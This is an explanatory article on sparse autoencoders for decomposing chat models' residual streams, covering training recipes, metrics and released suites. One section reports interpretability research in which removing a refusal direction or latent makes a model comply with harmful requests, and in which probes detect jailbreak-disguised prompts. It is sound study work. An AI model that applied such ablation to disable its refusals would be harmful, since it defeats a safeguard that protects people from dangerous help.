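# Pretrained sparse autoencoders for decomposing the residual streams of chat language models

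## What a sparse autoencoder does to a chat model's residual stream

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites one internal activation vector of a language model as a sum of a few directions chosen from a learned dictionary of many thousands. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, which examines a neural network's internals to work out how it produces its outputs. They hope that each direction in the dictionary stands for something a person can name, such as French text or an apology, so that the short list of active directions describes what the model is representing at that point in the text. Training a good SAE on a large model takes a lot of compute, so several groups publish theirs for others to download.

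### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector for each token. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google and the running example here, each vector is 5,376 numbers long. The vectors then pass through 62 layers, each with two parts. The attention block moves information between token positions, always from earlier positions to later ones. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It computes 21,504 hidden units, which are what people usually mean by the model's "neurons", and converts them back into a vector of the original length.

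Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each one adds its output to it:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream at a token position is the running total of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added there. After the last layer, the model turns this total into a score for every possible next token. Since each layer reads only from the stream, a single vector holds everything that the layers so far have passed on at that token, which makes the stream an attractive place to put an SAE. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, both number the layers from zero, so "the residual stream at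 layer 12" means the total after the thirteenth layer has made its addition.

### What chat training adds

A base model has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions exist on the web. To make a chat model, developers train the base model further on example conversations and then reward the replies that people or automated graders prefer. This changes the weights but not the architecture, so the residual stream vectors keep the same length. An SAE trained on the base model will therefore run on the chat model's vectors without an error, whether or not the result is meaningful.

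The other change is in the input. The chat template is a fixed format that turns a conversation's list of messages into one sequence of tokens. Each turn consists of an opening marker, a role name (user, assistant or, in many models, system), the text, and a closing marker. To get a reply, the software appends the marker that opens the assistant's turn and lets the model generate until it produces the closing one. The markers are tokens too, each with its own residual-stream vector. Ordinary web text contains almost none of them, so an SAE trained on it has had little or no training on those vectors.

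What a latent's activation means also depends on whether the token belongs to the user or the assistant. To find latents involved in refusal, He and colleagues ran a model on a request for a hacking guide followed by a polite refusal, and kept only the activations on the assistant's tokens. Latents that fire on the user's tokens could just as well reflect the topic of hacking.

### Why look for more directions than dimensions?

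There is little reason to expect each of the 5,376 numbers in the residual stream to mean something on its own. Layers read and write the stream through matrices, and a matrix can use any other direction as easily as a coordinate axis, so the natural unit is a direction. But a space of 5,376 dimensions has room for only 5,376 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model that can answer questions about proteins, baseball and Portuguese grammar presumably represents far more things than that.

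According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than they have dimensions by giving features directions that are only nearly perpendicular. High-dimensional spaces have room for an enormous number of such directions. However, reading one feature with a dot product also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference stays small if few features are active at once. SAEs are designed on the assumption that features are directions that add up and that only a few of them are present on any one token. But an SAE will also return a sparse decomposition of activations for which neither assumption holds, so the existence of a decomposition is not evidence for the hypothesis.

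Superposition was also the usual explanation for why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on seemingly unrelated inputs. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two and defines superposition as linearly representing more features than the activations have dimensions. The distinction became more important in late 2026, when several researchers argued that neurons are much less polysemantic than the field had assumed.

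In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated in October 2026 that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. The estimate is from a preliminary audit and depends on the cutoff for counting weak activations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper also from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron that looks like a mixture adds "John" both for the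 password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *Gemma Scope 2*, called Cammarata's essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. The number rises with model size, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest, although the share of neurons needed falls.

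Less of this carries over to the residual stream than one might think. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an MLP neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the stream. In Gemma 3 27B, some 286,000 such contributions are added on one token in a space of 5,376 dimensions, along with everything from the attention blocks. Even if every one of those neurons were perfectly clean, the total would still be a mixture. Many of them surely write related things, so the number of distinct concepts is smaller, but no one can recover the separate amounts from the total without some further assumption. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes the same position on theoretical grounds, expecting something like superposition in the stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not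 in the neurons.

The neuron results offer an alternative to decomposing the stream. A researcher can identify which neurons wrote to it, without training or downloading an SAE. That makes SAEs on MLP activations harder to justify. The case for using a learned dictionary on the stream itself is about as strong as before, though the 286,000 figure shows that an SAE which describes a token with 100 latents gives a coarse summary of what the layers did.

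### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE has two halves. For an activation x with n numbers and a dictionary of M latents, with M much larger than n, the encoder computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

and the decoder computes

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

W_enc is a matrix with one row per latent. The encoder takes the dot product of each row with x, adds a bias, and applies the activation rule σ, which sets most of the M results to zero. The output f(x) is a list of M non-negative numbers, each measuring how strongly one latent fires. W_dec has one column per latent, called the latent's decoder direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each scaled by how strongly its latent fires, plus a constant vector b_dec. McDougall and colleagues call these learned units "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concepts that the model supposedly represents, because it is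 uncertain whether the two match. The widths in their release range from about 16,000 to about a million latents, with targets of 10 to 150 active on an average token.

Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make x̂ close to x while keeping f(x) sparse. The original loss function was

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁,

the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latents' activations. No human labels enter at any point. The language model's own weights stay frozen, and reading off the latents leaves the model's output unchanged. The SAE affects the model only if someone feeds its output back in.

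### Four rules for which latents may fire

The choice of σ accounts for most of the difference between one kind of SAE and another. The 2023 papers used a ReLU, which passes positive numbers and zeroes negative ones, and left the rest to the L1 penalty in the loss above. This setup fixes the price of activation, λ, and lets everything else vary. The number of active latents differs from token to token, and the average is known only after training. It also has a side effect. Because the penalty falls on the size of each activation, the SAE can lower its loss by reporting every active latent as somewhat weaker than the best fit. (It could also cheat by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate, so training usually holds those directions to length one.)

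TopK drops the sparsity penalty. It keeps the k largest latent values on each token and zeroes the rest, so a comma gets exactly as many latents as a technical term. The minimum value a latent needs to be kept varies by token.

BatchTopK keeps the B × k largest latent activations across a training batch of B tokens, so each token has k active latents on average, but complicated tokens can have more and simple ones fewer. In ordinary use, this rule would make which latents are active for one sentence depend on the other sentences in the batch. Users instead apply one fixed threshold, estimated during training, to all latents.

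JumpReLU gives each latent i a learned threshold θᵢ of its own. A value above the threshold passes through unchanged and a value below it becomes zero. The loss penalizes the number of active latents directly:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀,

where ‖f(x)‖₀ counts the non-zero entries. Counting ignores size, so the pressure to under-report strength disappears. The difficulty is that a count changes in jumps, and gradient descent needs slopes. Training therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial slope for values close to the threshold. The thresholds are fixed once training ends, while the number of active latents still varies by token. To control the average, McDougall and colleagues replaced the plain count with a quadratic penalty on its distance from a chosen target. They describe JumpReLU as a slight improvement over the alternatives in the trade-off between sparsity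 and accuracy.

A TopK SAE always returns k latents, even on activations unlike its training data. The other three types apply thresholds (zero, in the case of ReLU), so the number of active latents can fall or rise sharply on such activations. An unusual count is a useful warning that TopK SAEs do not provide.

### A worked example

This invented example uses a residual stream with three dimensions and an SAE with five latents and the JumpReLU activation function. The residual stream activation is x = (1.3, 1.5, 0.6). Both biases are zero, and each encoder row equals the matching decoder direction. Real SAEs often start with matching rows and directions, which then diverge during training.

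| Latent | Decoder direction | Dot product with x | Threshold | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.30 | 1.40 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.50 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.98 | 0.50 | 1.98 |
| 5 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |

Two latents are active, so the reconstruction is 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.60 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.188, 1.584, 0.6). Subtracting it from x leaves an error of (0.112, −0.084, 0), and the squared error is 0.0125 + 0.0071 = 0.0196.

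The loss on this token is 0.0196 + 2λ. Without latent 3, the squared error would be 0.3796, so including latent 3 lowers the loss as long as λ is below 0.36. In general, activating one more latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ.

Applying a different activation rule to the same weights changes the reconstruction. With a plain ReLU, latents 1 and 2 also fire. They overlap with latent 4, so the sum counts the same content twice and the squared error rises to 3.92, nearly as bad as reconstructing nothing (4.30). In a ReLU SAE, a bias of −1.3 could keep latent 1 from firing here, but it would also subtract 1.3 from latent 1 on every token where it should fire. With k = 2, TopK keeps latents 4 and 2, and the squared error is 2.88. These errors don't count against ReLU or TopK, because an SAE trained under either rule would have learned different weights, but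 they do show that a downloaded SAE works only with its own rule and thresholds.

### L0, variance unexplained and delta loss

L0, one of three numbers that appear in nearly every evaluation, is the average number of active latents per token. The token in the example has two active latents, so it counts as 2 in that average. A low L0 gives shorter descriptions but usually a worse reconstruction.

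The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures the reconstruction itself:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the mean activation over the dataset. Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than guessing the mean every time. If the mean in the example were (0.3, 0.5, 0.6), guessing it would give a squared error of 2 on this token, and the SAE's 0.0196 is about 1% of that. Some papers report the fraction of variance explained instead, which is 1 minus the FVU. The weakness of both is that they weight every direction by its variance, and a few massive activations can supply most of the variance in a residual stream.

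Delta loss measures how much the model's predictions suffer from what the SAE fails to reconstruct. The evaluator first runs the model on some text and records its next-token loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next. On a second run, the evaluator splices in the SAE's reconstruction, replacing the activation at the chosen layer, and the forward pass continues from there. Delta loss is the increase in loss from the first run to the second. With natural logarithms, a delta loss of 0.1 means that the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability, as a geometric average.

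An SAE can have a good FVU but a bad delta loss if it drops a direction that has little variance but that later layers depend on heavily. He et al. saw a mild form of this when they compared SAEs with target L0s of 80 and 160. The larger target barely changed the variance explained, but it generally improved delta loss. When the two metrics conflict, delta loss is the better guide to what the model uses, but because it is averaged over all kinds of text, it can hide a serious failure on a rare kind.

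### From small models to released suites

SAEs became a standard tool for language models in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to the MLP of a one-layer transformer and Cunningham and colleagues applied them to small open models. In 2024 Anthropic applied them to Claude, its commercial chat model. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* recounts that when researchers there boosted a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought the bridge into its answers even when it was irrelevant. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced TopK SAEs for language models the same year. Outsiders could do little with SAEs on closed models, but in 2024 they also gained Gemma Scope, which He and colleagues describe as the first large-scale open suite. It covered every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and selected layers of the largest, and suites for Llama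 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 followed. Downloadable weights have also outlasted at least one hosted service. Goodfire launched an interface with *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* that let anyone adjust an SAE's latents on Llama 3 8B, but by February 2026 the company had deprecated both the interface and its API.

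## How the released suites are trained

Beyond the loss function, SAE trainers have to choose the text that produces the activations, handle layers whose activations differ enormously in size, and keep latents from going unused. The released suites differ most in their choice of text, which matters a good deal for chat models. McDougall and colleagues describe one of the fuller recipes, which was used for Gemma Scope 2. Every SAE for a chat model in that suite starts as an SAE for the base model.

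### Training on the base model

The trainers run a base Gemma 3 model on text from the same distribution as its pretraining data and record the residual stream vector at every token. Each vector is a training example that the SAE reconstructs on its own, so a shuffled batch of 4,096 can mix vectors from many documents.

Activations at different layers can differ in size by orders of magnitude. The squared error grows with the square of that size, but the number of active latents doesn't, so a λ that works at one layer would not work at another. McDougall and colleagues therefore divide all activations at a given site by one fixed number s, which makes the average of ‖x‖² equal to 1. After training, they multiply both biases and every threshold by s so that the SAE takes raw activations and returns reconstructions of the right size. This also makes each latent's activation s times larger than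 in training. Users don't need to normalize the inputs themselves, but a latent activation of 500 at one layer may be no stronger, relative to that layer's scale, than an activation of 5 at another.

Each decoder direction starts as a random vector of length one, and each encoder row starts as a copy of the matching direction. Both biases start at zero and the thresholds at 0.001. The loss on an activation x is

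‖x − x̂‖² + λ (2/L*) (‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)²,

where L* is the target number of active latents. Unlike a penalty on the plain count, this one also pushes the count back up if too few latents fire.

The constant is worth checking before reimplementing this, because the printed formula doesn't match the paper's description of it. According to the paper, the factor 2/L* makes the pressure toward sparsity roughly match that of the plain count when twice the target number of latents is active. The slope of the printed formula is 4λ(‖f(x)‖₀/L* − 1), which equals the plain count's slope, λ, at 1.25 times the target and is four times as steep at twice the target.

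A further penalty applies to latents that fire very often. A latent's firing frequency is the fraction of tokens in a batch on which it is active, and the straight-through estimator used for the count also provides a gradient for this frequency. With an aggressive setting, McDougall and colleagues eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They wanted to avoid such latents because automated interpretability scores are slightly lower for them. But if a model represents something on a fifth of all tokens, the penalty forces the SAE to spread it over several latents or leave it out.

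He and colleagues trained their Qwen3 suite, which they call Qwen3-Instruct SAE, with a close relative of this recipe:

| Setting | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen3-Instruct SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Adam, β₁ = 0, β₂ = 0.999 | Adam, β₁ = 0, β₂ = 0.999 |
| Learning rate | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Learning-rate warm-up | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Activations per batch | 4,096 | 20,480 |
| λ | not given | 1.0 |
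| Warm-up of λ from zero | 50,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
| Straight-through bandwidth | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The bandwidth sets how close to its threshold a value must be to receive the artificial slope. The warm-up of λ lets the SAE learn to reconstruct before it has to be sparse. This warm-up lasts for about 205 million activations in Gemma Scope 2 and about 41 million in the Qwen suite.

The Gemma trainers rescale the decoder directions to length one after every update. During training, they also subtract b_dec from each activation before encoding it. They fold this subtraction into b_enc when training ends, so the downloaded weights work with the plain encoder formula.

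### Matryoshka training and the end-to-end fine-tune

Sparsity has a side effect called feature absorption. Suppose one latent fires on words beginning with S and another on snakes. The SAE can lower its sparsity penalty on the word "snake" by adding the S direction to the snake latent's decoder direction and leaving the S latent off. A researcher who relies on the S latent then finds that it doesn't fire on "snake", for no visible reason.

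Gemma Scope 2 uses a Matryoshka loss, which is meant to reduce absorption. The latents have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries, such as the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000, and all of them. If the S latent is among the first 1,000 and the snake latent isn't, the smallest dictionary can represent the S in "snake" only if the S latent fires there. In SAEs for the 1B base model, McDougall and colleagues found that early latents fire much more often than late ones, although the order isn't strict. A low index is therefore some evidence that a latent is broad.

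For a select few SAEs there is a short extra stage. Squared error ignores how much later layers depend on a direction, so end-to-end fine-tuning adds a term for the change in the model's predictions after splicing. The loss is

(MSE + αβ KL) / (1 + β), with α = MSE / (KL + 10⁻⁸).

MSE is the reconstruction error. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's ordinary next-token probabilities and those after splicing, which is zero if they are identical. β sets the weight of the KL term relative to the MSE, and with β = 0 only the MSE counts. Because α rescales the KL term to the size of the MSE, the same β works across layers and widths. The training code treats α as a constant when it computes gradients. The rescaling also keeps the loss almost exactly equal to the MSE, so anyone running this has to log the KL separately to see whether it is falling.

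This stage is short because every step needs a backward pass through the language model, which takes a lot of compute. Trainers usually work from stored activations instead, and these have no gradients attached, a limitation that Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) point out in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*.

### Fine-tuning on the chat model's replies

McDougall and colleagues make an SAE for a chat model by continuing to train the base model's finished SAE on the chat model's activations. The prompts come from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations that people had with 25 different language models. The Gemma model generates its own replies in place of the original ones, and these rollouts supply the new training text. That seems right for most uses, since a person studying a chat model usually cares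 about text the model would produce, not how it processes another model's text.

Starting from the base SAE speeds up training and keeps the sparsity stable. It also lets researchers compare latents directly, because latent 5,000 in the chat SAE began as latent 5,000 in the base SAE. The latent may have changed during training, so a label written for the base version needs checking before reuse.

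The published evaluations are less informative about this stage. Unless the paper notes otherwise, they use pretraining text and exclude padding, start-of-sequence and end-of-sequence tokens. The interpretability scores by firing frequency come from the 1B base model. These evaluations don't show how well a chat SAE reconstructs the assistant's replies or the chat template's markers.

### What the other suites read

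Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (January 2025) presents SAEs that build on the company's earlier work with Llama 3 8B, in which it trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The assistant replies in that dataset come from 25 models, so most of them aren't what Llama would have written. Goodfire tested the SAEs partly by steering the model and having Claude 3.5 Sonnet score from 0 to 10 how well it took on behaviours such as talking like a pirate.

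He and colleagues trained their SAEs by running chat models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages with the advantage that anyone can obtain it. They mention no chat formatting in their paper. They held out 10% of a ten-billion-token sample for evaluation, so their reconstruction scores also measure performance on web text. However, they searched for refusal latents using the assistant's tokens in a conversation, a kind of input that was rare in the SAE's training data.

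*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses in-house pretraining data for all its SAEs, including those for the one chat model it covers. The remaining approach, FAST (Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training), comes from *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models* (2025), by Li, Ye and colleagues. They released all 240 SAEs from their comparison of three training methods on Llama and Qwen2.5 chat models. A third of the SAEs use FAST with text from five public collections of instructions and conversations, a third use the same text in the conventional way, and the rest use web text.

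| Suite | Model that produced the activations | Training text | Who wrote the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, base | Gemma 3 base | Gemma pretraining distribution | no replies as such |
| Gemma Scope 2, chat | Gemma 3 chat | OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts | the Gemma model |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 25 models |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 chat | FineWeb-Edu | no replies as such |
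| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, all base but one | in-house pretraining data | no replies as such |
| FAST | Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 chat | five instruction and conversation datasets | mostly other models |

### One conversation at a time

FAST also runs each conversation, wrapped in the model's chat template, through the model separately. Trainers commonly join documents end to end instead and cut the result into blocks of equal length, often 2,048 tokens. A conversation about taxes may then follow a cake recipe in the same block. The model can attend to everything earlier in the block, so the recipe affects the activations in the tax conversation. Li and colleagues call this attention contamination. FAST shuffles the activations in a large buffer, so the SAE still trains on tokens from many conversations at once.

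For comparison, SAEs were also trained on blocks of web text from the Pile, a public corpus, and on blocks made from the paper's own conversation data. The web-block and chat-block SAEs differ in their training data, while the chat-block and FAST SAEs differ in how the model processes that data. Each SAE was trained on 40.96 million tokens. The results below are base-2 logarithms of the mean squared error at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Lower is better, and a difference of 1 means a factor of two in the error.

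| Training | ReLU, special tokens | ReLU, all tokens | JumpReLU, special tokens | JumpReLU, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web blocks | 5.20 | 2.00 | −4.00 | −6.59 |
| Chat blocks | 1.51 | 1.47 | −8.07 | −6.85 |
| FAST | 0.65 | 1.39 | −9.76 | −9.17 |

The special tokens include the template's markers. The abstract gives the ReLU results for these tokens, and its first version presented them as ordinary errors when they are logarithms. The actual errors are 36.7 for web blocks, 2.8 for chat blocks and 1.6 for FAST. Chat data cuts the error by a factor of 13, and separate processing cuts it by a further factor of 1.8. Over all tokens, the same changes cut the ReLU error by factors of only 1.4 and 1.06. For the JumpReLU SAEs, chat data cuts the error over all tokens by a factor of 1.2 and separate processing by a factor of 5. It is therefore unclear from this experiment whether the data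 or the processing matters more.

FAST usually performs best. The paper reports that it has the lowest overall KL divergence in 11 of 12 configurations. But it does worse than chat-block training in some cases. At layer 4 of Llama 3.2 3B, the narrower FAST-trained JumpReLU SAE has about 23 times the error of its chat-block counterpart over all tokens. At layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, splicing in the FAST reconstruction produces about 50 times the KL divergence in the model's predictions at special tokens that the chat-block reconstruction does.

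The size of FAST's advantage over chat blocks is hard to judge for two reasons. First, Li and colleagues describe the chat template as a step of FAST but don't mention it for the chat blocks. If the blocks lacked it, some of FAST's gain on special tokens comes simply from having trained on them. Second, none of these comparisons includes L0, the average number of latents active per token. FAST's change in loss after splicing stays between −0.51% and 0.37%, while chat blocks reach 41% in one case, but near-perfect reconstruction is easy if a great many latents are active.

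Some of FAST's supporting experiments are more convincing. Cutting its conversations off at 2,048 tokens barely changed its results on Llama 3.1 8B, so longer context doesn't explain the advantage. GPT-4o rated 21.1% of FAST's latents for Llama 3.2 3B as showing a clear pattern with at most a couple of exceptions, compared with 10.2% for chat blocks and 7.0% for web blocks. However, it judged each latent only from the five contexts that activated it most strongly.

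Li and colleagues also put 512 tokens of unrelated text before each conversation. This lowered the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the average gradient divided by the gradient's variance. On Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.28 at the first step. The drop supports their proposed mechanism, but they measured the ratio over only the first 100 of about 320,000 steps, and noisy gradients early in training don't necessarily produce a worse final SAE.

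The revised version of *Breaking the Block* appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Separate processing looks like a sensible default for chat data. It reduced training time by about 15% to 21% compared with web blocks, but there is still no evidence of large gains at a fixed L0.

### Does chat text help find what matters?

Reconstruction error is a blunt way to judge training text. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tried a more pointed test, using a direction that earlier work had already tied to a chat model's behaviour. Arditi and colleagues had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the residual stream, and that removing it makes a model comply with harmful requests. To compute it, one averages the activations at the last token of the prompt over harmful requests and subtracts the average over harmless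 ones:

r = mean of x on harmful requests − mean of x on harmless requests.

Replacing each x with its reconstruction gives the SAE's version of the direction. The constant b_dec cancels out, which leaves

r̂ = W_dec (mean of f(x) on harmful requests − mean of f(x) on harmless requests).

The bracket contains one number per latent, the amount by which that latent fires more on harmful requests. If the SAE has learned a concept of refusal, a few of these numbers should account for most of the difference.

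Kissane and colleagues trained two ReLU SAEs on a middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one on the Pile and one on LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. They applied the chat template to both datasets, formatting each web document as if it were a user's instruction. On LMSYS text, the chat-trained SAE explained 81% of the variance with 57 active latents, while the web-trained SAE explained 75% with 75 active latents. On Pile text, the web-trained SAE was better by a similar margin.

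The web-trained SAE was slightly worse for chat by those numbers, but much worse at representing the refusal direction, r. To compare sparsity, the researchers took the latents with the largest differences and fitted new coefficients to reproduce r as closely as possible. The web-trained SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the chat-trained one. That single latent fires mainly on the template's markers at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal. The closest match in the web-trained SAE fires around words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and seems to represent talk of harm in general. The researchers also removed each latent's direction from the model at every layer and token. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat-trained latent's direction suppressed refusals better than removing the web-trained one's, and even slightly better than removing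 the refusal direction itself.

In one experiment, an SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model in this case. Suite names that include "instruct" or "chat", such as Qwen3-Instruct SAE, therefore need careful reading, since the word may describe only the model and not the training text.

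This is probably because requests for harmful help are rare on the web, and an SAE with 32,768 latents gains little from using one to represent them. *Domain-specific SAEs*, a 2024 post, quotes Anthropic's estimate that a concept which appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary of about a billion live latents before it gets its own latent. A trainer can therefore choose text in which the concept is common or make the SAE much wider. OpenAI used a wider SAE for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), with 2.1 million latents and 136 billion tokens of pretraining text run through the GPT-4o base model. The team then applied that SAE to conversations with later chat versions. Very narrow text might cause other problems. In a reply under the 2024 refusal post, one of its authors guessed that an SAE trained only on refusals would use its spare latents for niche combinations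 of features.

The refusal experiment is old and used a tiny model, with only one SAE per dataset. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared just 30% of their features when only the random seed changed. ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK ones. The refusal experiment's gap of 32 latents to one is large enough that chance probably doesn't explain it, but the exact ratio probably won't hold elsewhere.

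A later test at Google DeepMind suggests that chat data is useful but not sufficient. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised with kinds of jailbreak absent from the training set. A linear probe, a classifier that learns one direction from labelled examples, separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly even on the new jailbreaks, with an AUROC of 0.999 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). A single SAE latent couldn't fit the training examples. Classifiers built on about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on new jailbreaks.

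Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. The team had trained chat SAEs in more than one way, with consistent results, and reported results for the fine-tuned ones because they were faster to experiment with. That consistency mildly supports the shortcut Gemma Scope 2 later took. The remaining gap shows that an SAE can fail to capture information clearly present in the residual stream, even after training on the right kind of text.

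### Dead latents

A latent that never fires is dead, and it takes up width without contributing anything. TopK makes dead latents hard to revive because only the top k latents receive a gradient. If a latent's encoder row points in an unhelpful direction, the latent is never selected and so never updated.

*Qwen-Scope* deals with this through an auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues introduced at OpenAI. After the ordinary reconstruction there is an error left over, e = x − x̂. The trainers take the dead latents with the largest values on that token and use them to form a reconstruction ê of the error. The full loss is

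‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) ‖e − ê‖².

The dead latents now receive a gradient that moves them toward whatever the live ones fail to capture. Once such a latent is useful enough to get into the top k, it is no longer dead. The auxiliary loss has a weight of 1/32, which keeps it from interfering much with the main reconstruction loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o SAE used the same weight, with 512 latents in the auxiliary reconstruction. The Qwen team reports that almost all of its SAEs finished training with a negligible number of dead latents.

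Other suites may use fewer of their latents than their nominal width implies. Li and colleagues recorded the largest activation of every latent over 10,000 samples. For Llama 3.1 8B, 54% of the latents in the FAST SAE never rose above 0.5, compared with 59% in the SAE trained on web blocks and 64% in the one trained on chat blocks. These figures include weak latents as well as dead ones, so they are only upper limits on the share that is dead. Changing the training text can also leave latents inactive, and some trainers resample these by giving them new weights. McDougall and colleagues cite earlier DeepMind work for the claim that moving from a base model to a chat model typically doesn't require resampling a large share of the dictionary.

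### Very large activations

Massive activations cause a different problem, because they dominate the squared error. Suppose that one token in a thousand has an activation 100 times as long as the rest. Its squared length is 10,000 times as large, about ten times the total for the other 999 tokens. If an SAE is trained to minimize squared error, much of the training will go toward reconstructing that token. Dividing every activation by the same number doesn't help, because the outlier stays just as extreme relative to the others. The outlier also distorts the scaling. If the number is chosen to make the average squared length 1, the ordinary tokens end up with a squared length of about 0.09.

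The Qwen team discarded activations with extremely large norms before training. *Qwen-Scope* reports that these were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a sequence, but gives no cut-off. In an earlier study, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane and colleagues also excluded tokens with outlier norms, after finding that SAEs transferred well except on those tokens.

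The filter makes training steadier, but the SAE doesn't learn to reconstruct the vectors that the filter removes. Someone who substitutes Qwen-Scope reconstructions at every position of a prompt, including the first token, may be applying the SAE to vectors of this kind.

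## Choosing a suite, a layer, a width and a sparsity level

Most chat models have no published SAEs, and several of the others have them for only one to four layers, so there is often little to choose from. Base models are better covered. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 2 2B and 9B base models but for only three layers of one chat model. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but only the base version.

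Individuals have filled a few of the gaps by publishing SAEs on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, by daMS2005, documents SAEs for four layers of a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct Sparse Autoencoders*, by HuggingAnalist, is a briefer description of SAEs for four layers of a small Qwen model.

### What is available

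The table covers the residual stream only, although several suites also have SAEs for MLP and attention outputs. In the widths, "k" means 1,024 latents and "1m" means 1,048,576. Some download pages count in thousands instead, so a 64k SAE may appear as 65k and a 256k SAE as 262k.

| Suite | Models | Base or chat | Layers | Widths | L0 | Activation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | base; chat for 9B only | base: all of 2B and 9B, three of 27B; chat: 9, 20, 31 | base: 16k to 1m; chat: 16k, 128k | several per width | JumpReLU |
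| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | both | all, with more choice at four depths | all layers: 16k, 256k; four depths: 16k, 64k, 256k, 1m | all layers: 10, 100; four depths: 10, 50, 150 | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | base | all | 32k, 128k | about 50 | TopK, converted to JumpReLU |
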